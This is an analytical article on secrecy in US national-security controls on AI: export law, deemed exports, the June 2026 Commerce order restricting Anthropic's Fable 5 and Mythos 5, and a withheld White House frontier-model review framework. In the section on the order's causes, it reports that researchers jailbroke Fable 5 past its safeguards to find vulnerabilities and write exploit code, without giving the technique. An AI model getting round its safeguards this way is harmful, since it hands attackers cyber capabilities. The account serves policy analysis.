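# Public disclosure and confidentiality in national-security controls on AI

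## What can be secret in a national-security control

National-security controls on artificial intelligence (AI) are legal limits on who may buy, receive or use advanced AI chips and models. Governments impose them because a foreign army, spy agency or criminal group could use the same chips or models to cause harm. The United States makes most of these controls under export law, some publicly and some privately. In November 2026, the Commerce Department published a rule on chips in foreign data centres. On June 12 of that year, it had sent the AI company Anthropic an unannounced private letter about foreign persons' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, examines the episode. People disagree about how much of such a control a government may keep secret.

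### Export controls in the United States

An export control is a legal rule that forbids sending an item abroad, or giving it to a foreign person, without a government licence. The item can be a machine, software or know-how. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) dates the modern American system to 1940, when Congress let the President control exports of military equipment. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) now governs dual-use items, which have both civilian and military (or otherwise harmful) uses. Earlier statutes lapsed repeatedly, and presidents used emergency powers to keep the controls in force, but ECRA has no expiry date.

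The State Department licenses weapons exports, the Treasury runs sanctions, and the Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission control nuclear technology and equipment. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls dual-use items, including AI chips, through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The regulations include a public list that gives each controlled item a classification number and a reason for control. An item not on the list can still need a licence if the buyer or the intended use is dangerous enough.

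BIS can impose a duty on exporters in more than one way, and the method greatly affects how much can be kept secret. A published rule binds everyone who deals in the items it covers. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule, requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. It also covers foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS gave the public 60 days to comment but put the rule into force on the day of publication, so exporters could read the rule but had no say in it before it applied to them.

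A licence decision concerns one applicant. A company that wants to sell a controlled item tells BIS what the item is, who will receive it and where. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review the file, and each has 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. If they disagree, the case can go through three interagency bodies and finally to the President. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS must tell a refused applicant the legal basis for the refusal, the specific considerations behind it and the changes that would allow BIS to reconsider the application. The public normally sees none of this, because the statute keeps licensing records confidential by default.

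BIS can also inform a single company by letter that it now needs a licence for exports that BIS names. Lawyers call this an is-informed letter, after the phrase in the regulations. BIS (2024) explained in guidance to industry that each letter sets out the items or activities it covers, the policy BIS will apply to licence applications, and how to apply. A company that ignores the letter faces the same administrative and criminal penalties as one that breaks a published rule. The letter binds only its recipient, whereas an entry on one of BIS's public lists of restricted parties binds anyone in a transaction subject to the EAR. These letters have repeatedly concerned AI chips. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that the chip designer Nvidia received such letters in 2025 about exports to China.

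The law often lets BIS choose whether to announce a licence requirement privately or publicly. BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, a section of the EAR, opens with a prohibition that applies to everyone. It then lets BIS announce a further licence requirement either by individual notice or by an amendment published in the *Federal Register*, the government's official gazette. An official may give the individual notice orally if a signed letter follows within two working days. The section also sets out the standards for judging licence applications, so a company that receives a letter can look up how BIS will treat its application, although the letter itself is not public.

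An is-informed letter names one addressee, like a licence decision, but creates a new legal duty, like a rule. When BIS keeps such a letter private, outsiders cannot read part of the law, whereas they can still read the law that BIS applied in an unpublished licence refusal.

### Deemed exports

US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export. Suppose a laboratory in Ohio designs infrared cameras of a controlled type and hires an engineer who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa. If a colleague shows her the design drawings and explains them, then in law the laboratory has exported the technology to China. It needs a licence for that conversation if it would need one to ship the drawings there. The camera in this example comes from *Deemed Export*, guidance from the New Mexico Consortium, a research organisation.

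BIS's *Part 734*, which defines these terms for the EAR, says that controlled technology is released when inspecting an item reveals it to a foreign person, or when it is shared with them in speech or writing. The law treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If the engineer had since become a Canadian citizen, the laboratory would follow the rules for exports to Canada. If she had held a US green card, it would not need a licence, according to BIS's *Deemed exports*. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* says the rule exists because laboratory work is "an effective way to access sensitive technical information."

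Lawyers disagree about whether letting a foreigner query an AI model releases any technology to them. Harvard Law Review doubts that it does, since the user sees only the answer and not the model's code or its weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Deemed-export controls, which cover releases of technology to foreign nationals inside the country, are also hard to keep secret, because a laboratory has to sort its engineers by nationality to comply and the engineers will notice.

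### Five items to disclose or hide

People who argue about a "secret control" often have different parts of it in mind. A hypothetical control on hydrophones illustrates these parts. Hydrophones are underwater microphones that marine biologists use to track whales and navies use to track submarines. A government worried about them decides to require a licence to export the most sensitive ones.

| Item | What it covers | In the hydrophone control |
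|---|---|---|
| The rule | What needs a licence, and who must apply | Nobody may export a hydrophone that detects a submarine more than 10 km away without a licence |
| The test method | How officials find out whether an item falls under the rule | A naval laboratory tows a noise source away from the device, at set depths and frequencies, until the signal fades |
| The decision | What officials decided about a particular firm or sale | Officials refuse a small manufacturer permission to sell forty units to a foreign port authority |
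| The reasons and evidence | Why they decided it | An informant reports that the port authority passes equipment to its navy |
| The overall statistics | Totals across all cases | 200 applications in a year, 170 approvals, 30 refusals, a typical wait of 40 days |

The government has a strong reason to keep the informant's report secret, because disclosure could get the informant killed. That reason does not apply to the 10 km threshold, which reveals nothing about him. The government might publish the threshold but keep the test frequencies secret, because a manufacturer who knew them could build a device that performs badly at those frequencies and well at all the others. But an honest manufacturer whose device reaches about 9.8 km could then not be sure in advance whether it would test above or below the threshold.

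A government can publish a decision but keep the evidence for it secret, or keep individual decisions private but publish statistics on them every January. It could also announce that it has refused a sale without disclosing the rule it applied. The manufacturer would then know that it can't make that sale, but not whether the next one would be allowed.

Publishing one item can reveal another. If officials publish every decision, and they approve devices that reach 9 km and refuse devices that reach 11 km, readers can infer that the hidden threshold lies between the two. If the country has only one hydrophone manufacturer, a table showing a single refusal identifies the firm. Officials can reduce this risk by delaying publication, rounding the numbers or merging small categories. A government that hides one item may therefore have to publish another later or in less detail, but it does not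 have to hide all five.

American practice already separates some of what can be published from what is kept confidential. Using figures published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Congressional Research Service reported that BIS reviewed 1,320 licence applications for deemed exports in 2019, about 4 per cent of all the licence applications it received, and that 44.2 per cent of them concerned Chinese nationals. These figures show how heavily the control falls on one nationality without revealing anything about any individual engineer.

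### Kinds of secrecy, and secrecy from whom

Information about a national-security control can be secret because it is classified or because an agency has withheld it, and different people have the power to release each kind. Officials formally mark classified information as secret, and only people with a clearance and a need to know may read it. Withheld information is unclassified, and in many cases the agency could release it at any time. The US arrangement for reviewing frontier models, the most capable AI systems, before their release involves both kinds. The threshold that brings a model under review is classified. The procedures are withheld, and when HSF Kramer surveyed the arrangement in late June 2026, the government had released neither its standards nor its definitions.

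Commercially confidential information belongs to a firm, which usually wants to keep it from competitors more than from foreign states. BIS asked companies that wanted parts of their comments on the November rule kept confidential to mark the relevant pages, cite the legal authority for nondisclosure, and supply a public version. It treats any file without the proper marking as public. Is-informed letters, by contrast, can be kept secret without the company requesting or justifying it.

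Information about a control can be kept from the public but shared with legislators. Congress' *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025) does this for exports to parties that are located in arms-embargoed countries and also appear on one of two BIS lists of restricted parties. Every year the Commerce Department must give one House committee and one Senate committee the name of each applicant, the item, the end user, the estimated value and the decision. The Act exempts those details from public disclosure, but not the aggregate statistics. Information that could jeopardise an ongoing investigation is left out of the report, so the committees do not get it either. The law firm Akin Gump, in *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*, points out that Congress could already request the reported information,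 which the Act now requires Commerce to provide without a request.

The limits of that arrangement showed in March 2026, after Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrats on the two committees, had read the first licence for Nvidia to sell its H200 AI chips to China. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia’s H200 License Stirs Security Concern Among Top Democrats* (2026) reported that they warned the sale endangered national security but could not give details because of disclosure restrictions. Voters could not see the licence, so they had no means of judging whether the warning was right.

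Secrecy also varies by audience. A judge can read a document in private that the press, and sometimes the company bringing the case, may not see. A firm that sells a similar product may not know that BIS has restricted its competitor, or that BIS could restrict it too. Secrecy is hardest to maintain with the regulated firm, since it cannot obey a duty it does not know about, but officials can still withhold almost everything except the duty. Harvard Law Review observes that the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses without explaining which of those uses the two models made possible.

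### Two senses of legitimacy

Critics of secret controls call them illegitimate, which can mean two things. A control is legitimate in the normative sense if the people under it are morally obliged to obey it, even when they could evade it, and in the sociological sense if people accept it as rightful.

Whether people accept a control is a separate question from whether officials have the right to impose it. If nobody outside the government and one manufacturer knows of the hydrophone control, it may run for years without objection, but that is little evidence that officials had the right to impose it in secret. A well-founded control can also fail to win acceptance, for instance because exporters suspect favouritism and officials, bound to secrecy, cannot disprove it. Surveys, lawsuits and patterns of compliance can show whether people accept a control, but whether officials have a right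 to be obeyed has to be argued from principles about law and authority.

The question for AI controls is which of the five items a government may keep secret, from whom, and for how long, before the control loses its legitimacy or the acceptance it needs to work. Separating these choices removes some of the apparent conflict between secrecy and disclosure. For example, a government can protect an informant and still tell exporters the threshold. Secrecy and disclosure do conflict when knowing the threshold would help someone evade the control, or when the secret evidence is the only thing that could show the decision was a mistake.

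## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one AI model in two versions. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an is-informed letter (the June 2026 letter) that required a licence before any foreign person could use either version. Anthropic shut both down for everyone that evening. Most of what Lutnick wrote became public within days, but the evidence behind the order and the full terms of its withdrawal did not.

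### From the order to its withdrawal

Anthropic and the government were already in conflict. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national-security blacklist, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Anthropic still tested Fable 5 with officials before releasing it, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the officials approved it.

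The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12. It gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its main demand was that Anthropic get a licence before exporting the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located," according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report. The term includes anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order covered some of Anthropic's own staff. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company could apply through BIS's usual online portal. The requirement would last until a later letter changed or ended it. Lutnick threatened criminal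 and civil penalties if the company disobeyed.

The order's terms allowed Americans to keep using both models. But Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and used an export control to take the model away from Americans too. One official told Axios that the administration had first tried, and failed, to get Anthropic to pause the release. That suggests officials wanted a general pause, but it doesn't prove that they wrote the letter to achieve one.

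On June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. The company's technical staff met Commerce officials the next day, and on June 16 Bloomberg published the June 2026 letter. On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter. It let a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), but it kept the restrictions on Fable 5. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back online on July 1.

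### Two accounts of the cause

Both sides agree that the dispute began with a jailbreak, a way of getting an AI model to do something that its safeguards should block. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, got past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model then identified some software vulnerabilities. The two sides disagree about how dangerous this was and how Anthropic reacted when officials raised it.

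A senior administration official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). The administration said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave Fable 5's users the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model, and that Anthropic did not take the problem seriously enough. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a similar account by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort after the company refused.

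A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything. The source said that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Anthropic said publicly that officials had given it only verbal evidence, that the jailbreak was narrow, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same minor flaws.

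Anthropic published more detail on June 30. In its tests, several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same vulnerabilities. The Amazon researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of them, which Anthropic had not mentioned in its June 12 statement. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration.

These results come from an interested party, but a cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings took a similar view, saying that the Amazon team was "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI," according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. The tests cover only the flaws in Amazon's report, so they can't rule out that the same technique would have exposed more dangerous abilities, as officials said they feared. But officials published no test results showing that it would have.

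Reporters also heard other explanations for the order. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said that officials never raised this with the company. Some observers suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic for the earlier dispute over military uses. Each explanation implies a different remedy. A better safeguard would address the jailbreak, for example, but would not stop a foreign group that already had access to the less restricted model. Because the government did not publish its reasons, outsiders could not tell which remedy it wanted.

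### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which gives the Commerce Department power over emerging technologies, and section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which deals with foreign military intelligence. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the ECRA power.

Section 4817, which FindLaw reproduces, requires a process, including a period for public notice and comment, in which several agencies identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The Commerce Department must then control these technologies. It may do so by publishing regulations or, as an interim measure, by telling a particular company that it needs a licence. The statute therefore allows a private letter, but only for technology that agencies have identified through a process open to public comment. In Office of Representative Liccardo's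 *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of the House, from both parties, asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the required process before it restricted the two models. If the department did not follow it, section 4817 is a weak basis for the order.

The same section bars the department from using this power on anything exempt under a separate emergency-powers statute, including "informational materials." Harvard Law Review notes that a company suing over the order has argued that Fable 5 and its answers are such materials.

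The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the military-intelligence controls in January 2021, in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021), after Congress told the President to control exports connected with foreign military intelligence services. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that an item is for military-intelligence use in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or a country on one of two further lists (PocketLaw, *Section 744.22*). Under paragraph (b) of that section, BIS can require a licence even when the exporter knows of no such use, if BIS finds an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a military-intelligence user.

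Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says public information about the models' offensive abilities provides some factual basis for that risk, but the firm knows of no precedent for using this provision against every foreign person worldwide. Under the order, Anthropic needed the same kind of licence to serve a Norwegian accountant as a Russian intelligence officer. The government could reply that an intelligence officer can pose as a Norwegian accountant and that Anthropic had no way to tell them apart. This is a reasonable argument for a broad order, but it would justify an equally broad order against almost any online service that a spy might find useful.

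The hardest step was to treat access to a model as an export, since users see only its answers. BIS had told companies in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In January the House had passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacked that power, although legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power an agency may already have.

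Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have wanted to control: the model's weights, dangerous answers, or any use of the model. The weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would have affected foreign employees rather than ordinary users, and might have locked out some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak.

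Commerce's best argument for controlling all use rests on distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have copied abilities from its models this way. If enough answers can transfer an ability, giving access to the model partly achieves what handing over the weights would. Harvard Law Review replies that merely potential access to technology is not a release, as BIS said in 2016. It adds that, under the EAR, giving a foreign person in the United States the machine-readable version of an ordinary program is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it. Distillation also takes a great many questions, so the argument supports limiting bulk use better than banning all use.

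Rozenshtein also raises the argument that the models' answers are themselves technology. ECRA defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. If Fable 5 gave a foreign user the information needed to build a controlled hacking tool, that answer could count as controlled technology, and the user would plainly have received it. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models, not particular answers, and named no controlled item that the answers would help someone make. Most answers, such as a recipe or a summary of a contract, have nothing to do with controlled items. Rozenshtein therefore thinks that a ban on all foreign use depends on whether Anthropic's safeguards could reliably block the dangerous answers. Anthropic and the government disagreed about this, and the government kept its evidence private.

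*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) gives a broader version of the government's case, that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. This is a good reason for Congress or BIS to write a rule about access to models, but a weaker reason to read such a rule into regulations that BIS had for years interpreted the other way.

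### Which parts were secret

The five items a control can disclose or hide came out at very different speeds.

| Item | Secret from | For how long | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | The public | A few hours in outline, four days in full | Anthropic announced it on June 12, and Bloomberg published the letter on June 16 |
| The test method | The public | Still unpublished in mid-July | It did not come out |
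| The decisions | The public | Hours or days | Anthropic's announcements, leaked letters and a post by Lutnick |
| The reasons and evidence | The public, and at first Anthropic | 18 days for Anthropic's fuller account; officials published no evidence | Anthropic's posts and anonymous officials |
| The overall statistics | The public, and at least some members of Congress | Still unknown on June 18 | House members asked for them |

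The order became public quickly because Anthropic had to withdraw a product that it had offered to hundreds of millions of people, and it could hardly avoid explaining why. By contrast, the Commerce Department does not publish its letters about chip sales to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), and few outsiders notice when a manufacturer stops shipping to one buyer. The department declined to comment when Bloomberg obtained a copy of the Anthropic letter, but Lutnick himself announced the lifting of the restrictions in a post that Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes.

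Even a few days of secrecy made it hard to identify the legal basis for the order. Before they could read the letter, Just Security's lawyers correctly guessed that it rested on ECRA, but they described a power concerning weapons of mass destruction, whereas Lutnick had cited one concerning military intelligence. Publishing the letter showed which power he had used without helping anyone jailbreak Fable 5, because he had not described the technique. The government would have lost little by publishing the letter itself on June 12.

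Much less was known about the test method. The House members asked which technical evaluations lay behind the order, who had carried them out, and whether officials had judged other models by the same standard. Hoefer explains that the standard matters because a government could restrict only models that add to what an adversary can already do with other tools, or it could restrict any model with a dangerous ability, however common that ability is. Anthropic's comparison with other models is a strong defence under the narrower standard but almost irrelevant under the broader one. Other developers did not know which standard applied, so they could not judge whether their own models might be restricted next.

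Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models, examined Fable 5's June safeguards and the improved ones that replaced them. According to Anthropic, whose account is the only public source for CAISI's view, the researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong." If that summary is accurate, it is unclear why the department's leadership thought the original safeguards were too weak.

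Less was made public about the decisions than about the rule. An annex to Lutnick's second letter listed the organisations that could use Mythos 5. Axios quoted the letter but did not name them, and Anthropic described them only as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. A company could learn that it had been left out, but not the reason.

Officials at first told Anthropic less about their reasons than BIS must tell a company whose licence application it refuses. The June 2026 letter mentioned a risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, but not the facts that led officials to that conclusion. The company had to work out the rest from conversations with officials and from a report it believed was the basis for the order. It eventually learned enough to build a new safeguard, but the public had to rely on Anthropic's description of the report.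 The House members offered to meet in a classified setting if necessary, so they were willing to keep sensitive evidence from the public as long as Congress could see it.

The most useful statistic would be the number of AI developers that have received such letters. The House members asked whether there were any others. A developer that received one before releasing a model could delay the release and give another reason, without its customers knowing. Even a complete count of letters would miss informal requests, such as the one that preceded OpenAI's decision to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

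### The terms of the lifting

Lutnick withdrew the order at least partly because of commitments Anthropic had made. In the June 26 letter, he wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, but he did not elaborate. The June 30 letter was somewhat more specific. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), it listed three commitments: Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them, report malicious activity, and cooperate with officials on protocols and standards for both its existing models and later ones. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

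Anthropic published its own, longer list of commitments the same day. It promised to give the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would also quickly share information about serious jailbreaks and misuse, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry. The company said it had added a new classifier to Fable 5, an automated filter that checks requests and answers, and that the filter blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming.

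The two lists overlap, but how closely is unclear. Anthropic described its list as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. It did not say which promises Lutnick had made a condition of lifting the order, how early the government would get access, or how much computing power Anthropic would provide. Spencer Fane wrote in mid-July that the terms remained undisclosed, and that Lutnick's letter set no criteria for bringing the controls back and did not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal. Without the terms, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic is keeping them, or whether it accepted duties that Commerce had no legal power to impose. The latter is a real possibility because the order's legal basis was so doubtful.

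The government kept some influence over Mythos 5 after the licence requirement ended. On June 30, Anthropic wrote that it no longer needed a licence to serve more partners in the United States and abroad, but was still coordinating with officials to extend access to them. On September 2, Lutnick told Axios that he now trusted the company and that it had "done what we asked" (Axios, *Lutnick*, 2026), but only part of what the government asked for is public.

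## The unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models

Ten days before Lutnick's June 2026 letter to Anthropic, President Trump ordered officials to design a milder arrangement, in which developers would volunteer their most capable models for government review before release. Officials finished this review framework by August 1, 2026, but the White House has refused to publish it. Lutnick's letter, which bound only Anthropic, became public within four days. The framework is open to all top-tier American developers, but most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from people who attended a briefing.

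### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Much of it concerns protecting government computers and critical infrastructure from hackers. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a way of testing AI models and a framework for reviewing them.

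Under section 3(a), the departments must develop a "classified benchmarking process" to measure models' cyber abilities and must determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, makes that determination after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate." The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone design a pathogen would not reach the threshold.

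Under the framework in Section 3(b), a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days, on agreed terms of confidentiality and security. The developer can also work with officials to choose trusted partners, the organisations that may use the model before the public can. An earlier draft set the limit on access at 90 days, according to a Politico report that SiliconANGLE (2026) summarises.

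The order's 30-day period ends when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners," though press accounts usually describe it as a period before public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have exclusive access, so a developer could keep to the 30 days and still wait months before selling the model to the public.

Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

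The order calls the benchmarking process classified. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* treats the threshold as classified too, because that process produces it. The order neither classifies the framework nor requires anyone to publish it. A plausible reason for treating the framework differently is that a developer that knew the test could game it, like the hydrophone manufacturer, but knowing the review procedure would not help.

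### Finished and withheld

On August 3, a White House official told Axios that the framework was complete by the deadline. The official would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Many observers had expected to read the final version because it was not classified, but the official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

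Staff from technology companies went to the White House the next day to go over the framework. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and a number of smaller companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) adds Google, but cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that companies the White House had not invited did not know what was in it. The White House gave no reason for keeping the framework private.

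Protect Democracy, a non-profit, tried to obtain the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request government records. It wrote to four agencies on August 7 and sued them on September 1. In its *Complaint* (2026), it seeks the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of the participants and the criteria for access, but expressly excludes the classified benchmark and threshold. The complaint also covers GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities set up under the same order, whose members and terms the government has not published. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right also asked the White House to release the framework.

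In September, the government sent Protect Democracy 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that officials had redacted almost everything of interest, although the pages showed that two senior technology officials took part in the discussions.

A full refusal followed on October 30. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a report on a small news site, says the accompanying index lists 30 records totalling 60 pages. One, dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models," is seven pages long and may be the whole framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides.

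According to Bot Mutiny, officials withheld the seven pages under three of FOIA's exemptions. Exemption 1 protects classified information, Exemption 3 protects information that another statute makes confidential, and Exemption 5 protects privileged material such as internal deliberations. Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August that the framework was unclassified. The document might contain a few classified details, such as the threshold, but officials could have blacked those out. Instead, they claimed they could not release any part of the 60 pages. They might also have classified the document after August. Exemption 5 is an odd fit for a finished framework that officials had already gone over with companies.

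The framework's legal basis is also unknown. Protect Democracy says the government has not named a statute that authorises it. According to the index, a May 24 draft of the executive order discusses legal authorities, so officials evidently considered the question. The government may not need a specific statute to invite developers to a review they can refuse, but it needs one to make the review mandatory. The withheld discussion could show whether officials thought they had such a statute.

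### What reached the press

People briefed on the August 4 meetings described several of the framework's provisions to reporters. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, it defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national-security risks. Closed-source here means that the developer does not let the public download the model's weights. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk," so even the companies at the briefing could not tell from the wording which models were covered. A developer can find out from the government whether a particular model is covered, but a start-up deciding whether to build such a model has no published standard to consult.

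During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, and detailed logs record who uses it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned in July that sensitive information about models would make government systems a more attractive target for attackers, a danger these precautions address. The existence of the logs could be published without helping a thief, although the location of the servers might help one.

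Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, the provision is significant, because companies often use their new models internally before release, and many proposals for regulating AI have ignored that use. A developer would temporarily lose the use of its best model, perhaps including for its own research. Outsiders can't judge the burden without knowing how strict the limit is and whether it has exceptions.

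Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that the National Cyber Director, the Treasury Secretary and the Commerce Secretary jointly lead the reviews, and that the White House has put no single office in charge. A developer that disagreed with a review's outcome might not know which of them to appeal to.

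The most disputed provision exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, citing three people familiar with the policy. Axios adds that the framework expressly disclaims any restriction on open models after their release. Nolan points out that the provision exempts the Chinese models that worry Washington most, from companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

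The exemption probably makes little difference for Chinese models, because their developers would be unlikely to volunteer for an American review and officials can download the weights and test them anyway. It matters more for American open models. A developer can't recall weights once people have copied them, so only a review before release could prevent harm. Some companies that work with open models dislike the exemption because they fear customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Since the framework is private, these companies don't know whether they could voluntarily submit a model to get the same approval.

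In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) wrote in mid-October that it was still unknown which models the framework covers and who has access to it. Conner also asked whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute also tests American models.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, had regularly published evaluations of AI models, including one of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. About a week after Trump signed the order, Hsiao (2026) relayed a report that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models.

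Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter of June 26 (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported the NSA's role in testing models, but wanted CAISI to work alongside it and to publish its research "to the extent possible." He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI had shown the public how Chinese models compared with American ones. CAISI had also described security vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's models so that American businesses could avoid them. The DeepSeek example is a strong one, because a security warning does little good if the businesses choosing a model can't read it.

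CAISI published at least one more evaluation after that, on July 23. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written with the British institute and released by CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with other models on a test of turning known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. But ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November 8, reports that CAISI has stopped publishing its research and that members of Congress began asking why in August. The July assessment therefore looks like an exception rather than a return to regular publication. Officials may be more willing to publish results about Chinese models than about American ones, but a single assessment is weak evidence of this.

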